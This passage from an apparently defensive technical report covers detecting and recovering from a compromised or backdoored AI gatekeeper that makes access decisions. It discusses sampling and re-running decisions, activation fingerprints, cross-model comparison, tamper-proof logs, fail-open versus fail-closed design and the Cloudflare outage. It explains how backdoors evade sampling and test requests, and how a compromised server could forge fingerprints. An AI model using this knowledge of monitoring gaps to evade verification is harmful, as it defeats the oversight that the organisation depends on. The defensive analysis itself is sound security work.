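Re-running a random sample of decisions works poorly against an intruder who wants only one wrongful approval. An organisation that makes 10 million decisions a year makes about 27,400 a day, so a daily sample of 3,200 has a 12% chance of including any particular decision. The organisation would do better to re-run every decision that grants administrator access and sample the rest. Re-running all decisions would take perhaps one more GPU server, which costs about $26,000 a year at $3 an hour.

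The gatekeeper can also send a compressed record of its internal calculations, called an activation fingerprint, with each answer. Using these fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues could detect the four-bit model from two tokens. But *DiFR* and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warn that a fingerprint shows only that an answer is consistent with the model's calculations. A compromised server could write "allow" itself, run the sound model over that answer and send a genuine fingerprint. The clean machine must therefore also work out the verdict itself.

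Customers usually can't re-run a provider's private model, though they have some reason to check what they are getting. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the original weights. The mismatch could simply reflect the use of cheaper, compressed versions.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider prove its calculations on a random sample of requests. Logging slows the service by no more than about 1%, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The check caught at least 40% of the individual answers that came from a smaller substitute model, but as few as 1.3% of those from a compressed one. The estimated false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000. The design assumes a provider that cuts costs on at least 10% of requests, so it would almost certainly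 miss a backdoor used twice a year. Purely mathematical proofs need less trust in hardware but are far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

### Comparison with a different model

A clean copy of a backdoored model has the same backdoor, so re-running past decisions on the copy won't expose it. A model with a different base and different training data might refuse a request that the backdoor caused the original to approve.

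Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

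Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These results concern ordinary errors. The comparison is probably better at catching tampering, because a second model is unlikely to share a planted backdoor unless it was trained on the same poisoned data. If the second model wrongly approves 17% of forbidden requests, the comparison would flag about 83% of the wrongful approvals that a backdoor produces. The share would be lower if the attacker had a copy of the second model and could choose requests that it also approves.

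Models that are working properly also disagree. If they disagreed on 1% of requests, staff would have 274 cases a day to examine. A small organisation might examine individual disagreements only for decisions about administrator accounts and payroll, and monitor the overall rate of disagreement for the rest.

### Logs that the decision system can't rewrite

The enforcement point, the signing service and the gatekeeper can each send a separate log to storage where none of them can change or delete entries. The people who run the gatekeeper shouldn't administer that storage. A program then checks that every access has a matching token, every token a matching decision, and every decision a matching request. A forged token shows up as an access whose token has no matching decision.

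At 2 kilobytes per decision, logs of 10 million decisions take up 20 gigabytes, so storage is cheap. Privacy is a bigger concern, because re-running a decision requires the full request, which may contain personal details or a pasted password. Few people should be able to read these logs, and the organisation needs a date for deleting them.

Logs don't show that a decision was wrong, because when an altered model wrongly approves a request, the entries are still complete and consistent. A compromised enforcement point could also let someone in without recording it, so the payroll database needs its own log.

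| Compromise | Test requests | Re-running decisions | A different model | Independent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model that approves almost everything | Catch it | Catches it | Catches it | May show a surge in access |
| Weights altered to change a few chosen decisions | Miss it unless they compare internal numbers | Catches it if the sample includes one | May catch it | Miss it |
| Backdoor in the approved model | Miss it without the trigger | Misses it | May catch it | Miss it |
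| Server that changes selected requests or verdicts | Miss it if the server spares the tests | Catches it if the sample includes one | May catch it | Catch it only if the entries conflict |
| Stolen signing key | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it |

### Altered weights outside the laboratory

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker altering the weights of a working access decision system. In the SolarWinds, Microsoft and LiteLLM break-ins, the attackers went after keys and software releases. The nearest cases that Chauvin and colleagues mention are three incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the instructions given to Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The changes didn't affect Grok's weights, and Grok wasn't controlling access.

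The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has altered such a model. An organisation that counts only the model's errors could easily mistake a few wrongful approvals for ordinary ones, and a victim has little reason to publish what it finds. But stealing a key is usually easier than altering a model, and it gives the attacker more. An organisation with little money for security should therefore protect its keys and software first.

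### Failing closed and failing open

A gatekeeper may stop responding because of an attack, a fault or a decision to switch it off. The enforcement point must then either refuse requests (fail closed), as Claude Code does, or allow them (fail open). Failing open lets in any attacker who can crash the gatekeeper.

Suppose a shop's public website uses a model to keep out bots. If the model fails, the site can reasonably fail open for its product pages, which anyone may read. The worst likely result is that bots copy the pages and add traffic for a few hours. The staff login on the same site should still fail closed.

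If the model that controls access to a hospital's patient records crashes, strangers must not be able to read them. But refusing everyone could be fatal if an unconscious patient has an allergy that a doctor needs to know about. The record system should fail closed, refusing access to most people, with a fixed rule that lets clinical staff on duty open a record in an emergency. They would enter a reason, and someone would review each use the next day. This rule has to work without the model, and someone will occasionally abuse it.

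When Claude Code runs unattended, Anthropic has it end the session after its reviewer repeatedly refuses actions, because no one is there to make the decision. This is sensible for a coding task, which can wait, but an attacker who altered the reviewer to refuse everything could end every unattended session.

### The Cloudflare outage

Many websites send their traffic through Cloudflare, which filters out attacks and bots. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file for Cloudflare's bot-detection model disrupted much of that traffic for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) attributes the outage to its own mistake, not an attack.

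The model scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model considers, and Cloudflare sends a new version to its whole network every few minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made the query that generates the file return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

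Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one crashed and returned error pages, while the older one kept working but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as the score of a bot. Sites that blocked bots therefore turned away real visitors. A missing score needs its own value, such as "unknown", so that each customer can write a rule for handling it.

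Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed. People who couldn't sign in saw an error page and never reached the application, while those already signed in could continue. Many customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

The engineers first suspected an attack. The database cluster was only partly updated, so it sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. At 14:24 the engineers stopped sending out new files, then restored an old one they knew was good and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, but a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel for part of the next hour.

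An attacker who could edit such a file wouldn't need to change the model's weights or break into each server, because the company's own distribution system would spread the damage. Checking the file's size and trying it on a few machines before sending it to the rest would probably have contained this fault. These steps would slightly delay every update, which matters because Cloudflare updates the file often to keep up with new bots. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own files as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network, though these switches will need strong protection too.

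An outage can also lead people to weaken their own defences. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including who approved emergency network changes and whether services set up "just for now" had become permanent. An attacker could cause an outage to encourage such changes, so it helps to agree on the fallback beforehand.

### How long an intruder keeps access

The exposure is the time during which an intruder can use access that a compromised system granted:

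exposure = time to detection + time to revocation + remaining token life

Suppose an attacker alters a gatekeeper at 09:00 on Monday. A nightly re-run of the day's decisions finds a mismatch at 02:00 on Tuesday, 17 hours later. Staff then need two hours to stop the system issuing tokens. Tokens last an hour, so one issued at the last moment works until 05:00. The exposure is 17 + 2 + 1 = 20 hours.

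Five-minute tokens would reduce this only to 19 hours and 5 minutes. Re-running decisions every hour would reduce it to about four hours. If tokens lasted 24 hours and nobody could revoke them, like Microsoft's Actor tokens, it would be 43 hours.

The last term falls to zero if staff can cancel issued tokens and every enforcement point checks for cancellations. If the attacker has the signing key, it lasts until every enforcement point stops accepting the key. The formula doesn't cover accounts the attacker created or files already copied, which remain a problem after the last token expires.

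### Recovery in order

The order of recovery matters because an intruder who is still inside can steal the new keys or alter the new model.

1. Isolate the gatekeeper, its gateway and the signing service from the network. Leave the machines switched on until someone has copied their memory, because evidence there disappears when the power goes off.
2. Switch the enforcement point to fixed rules stored on another machine. In the earlier example, the 400 ordinary user-resource pairs would stay open and a person would decide on the 500 possible exceptions. This needs to happen within minutes of the first step, or everyone will be locked out.
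3. Revoke the signing key, outstanding tokens and every credential the affected machines held, working from a clean computer. Check the list of accepted public keys for any that the intruder added.
4. Rebuild the servers from releases and settings that date from before the break-in. A backup made during the exposure may contain the intruder's changes.
5. Replace the model. A fresh copy of the signed weights is enough if someone altered only the copy in memory. A poisoned update calls for an earlier version, and theft or a backdoor in the base model calls for a different one. *LM-Fix* can repair a few flipped weights over 100 times faster than a full reload, but it relies on stored data that an intruder might also have changed.
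6. Review the decisions made during the exposure, and undo the wrongful ones.

The review can be quick if the approved model was sound. A 30-day exposure covers about 820,000 decisions, and a clean copy of the model that handles 100 a second could re-run them in under two and a half hours. Staff would then examine the approvals that the clean copy refuses. If the approved model had a backdoor, they would have to re-run the decisions on a different model. If that model disagreed with 1% of the original decisions, staff would have about 8,200 cases to read. They would check grants of administrator access first, because the intruder may have used them to create other accounts or change the rules.

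The organisation also needs to correct wrongful refusals, especially where someone lost access to their own records. It can then reconnect users in groups, so that a rush of logins doesn't overload the new system the way one overloaded Cloudflare's control panel.
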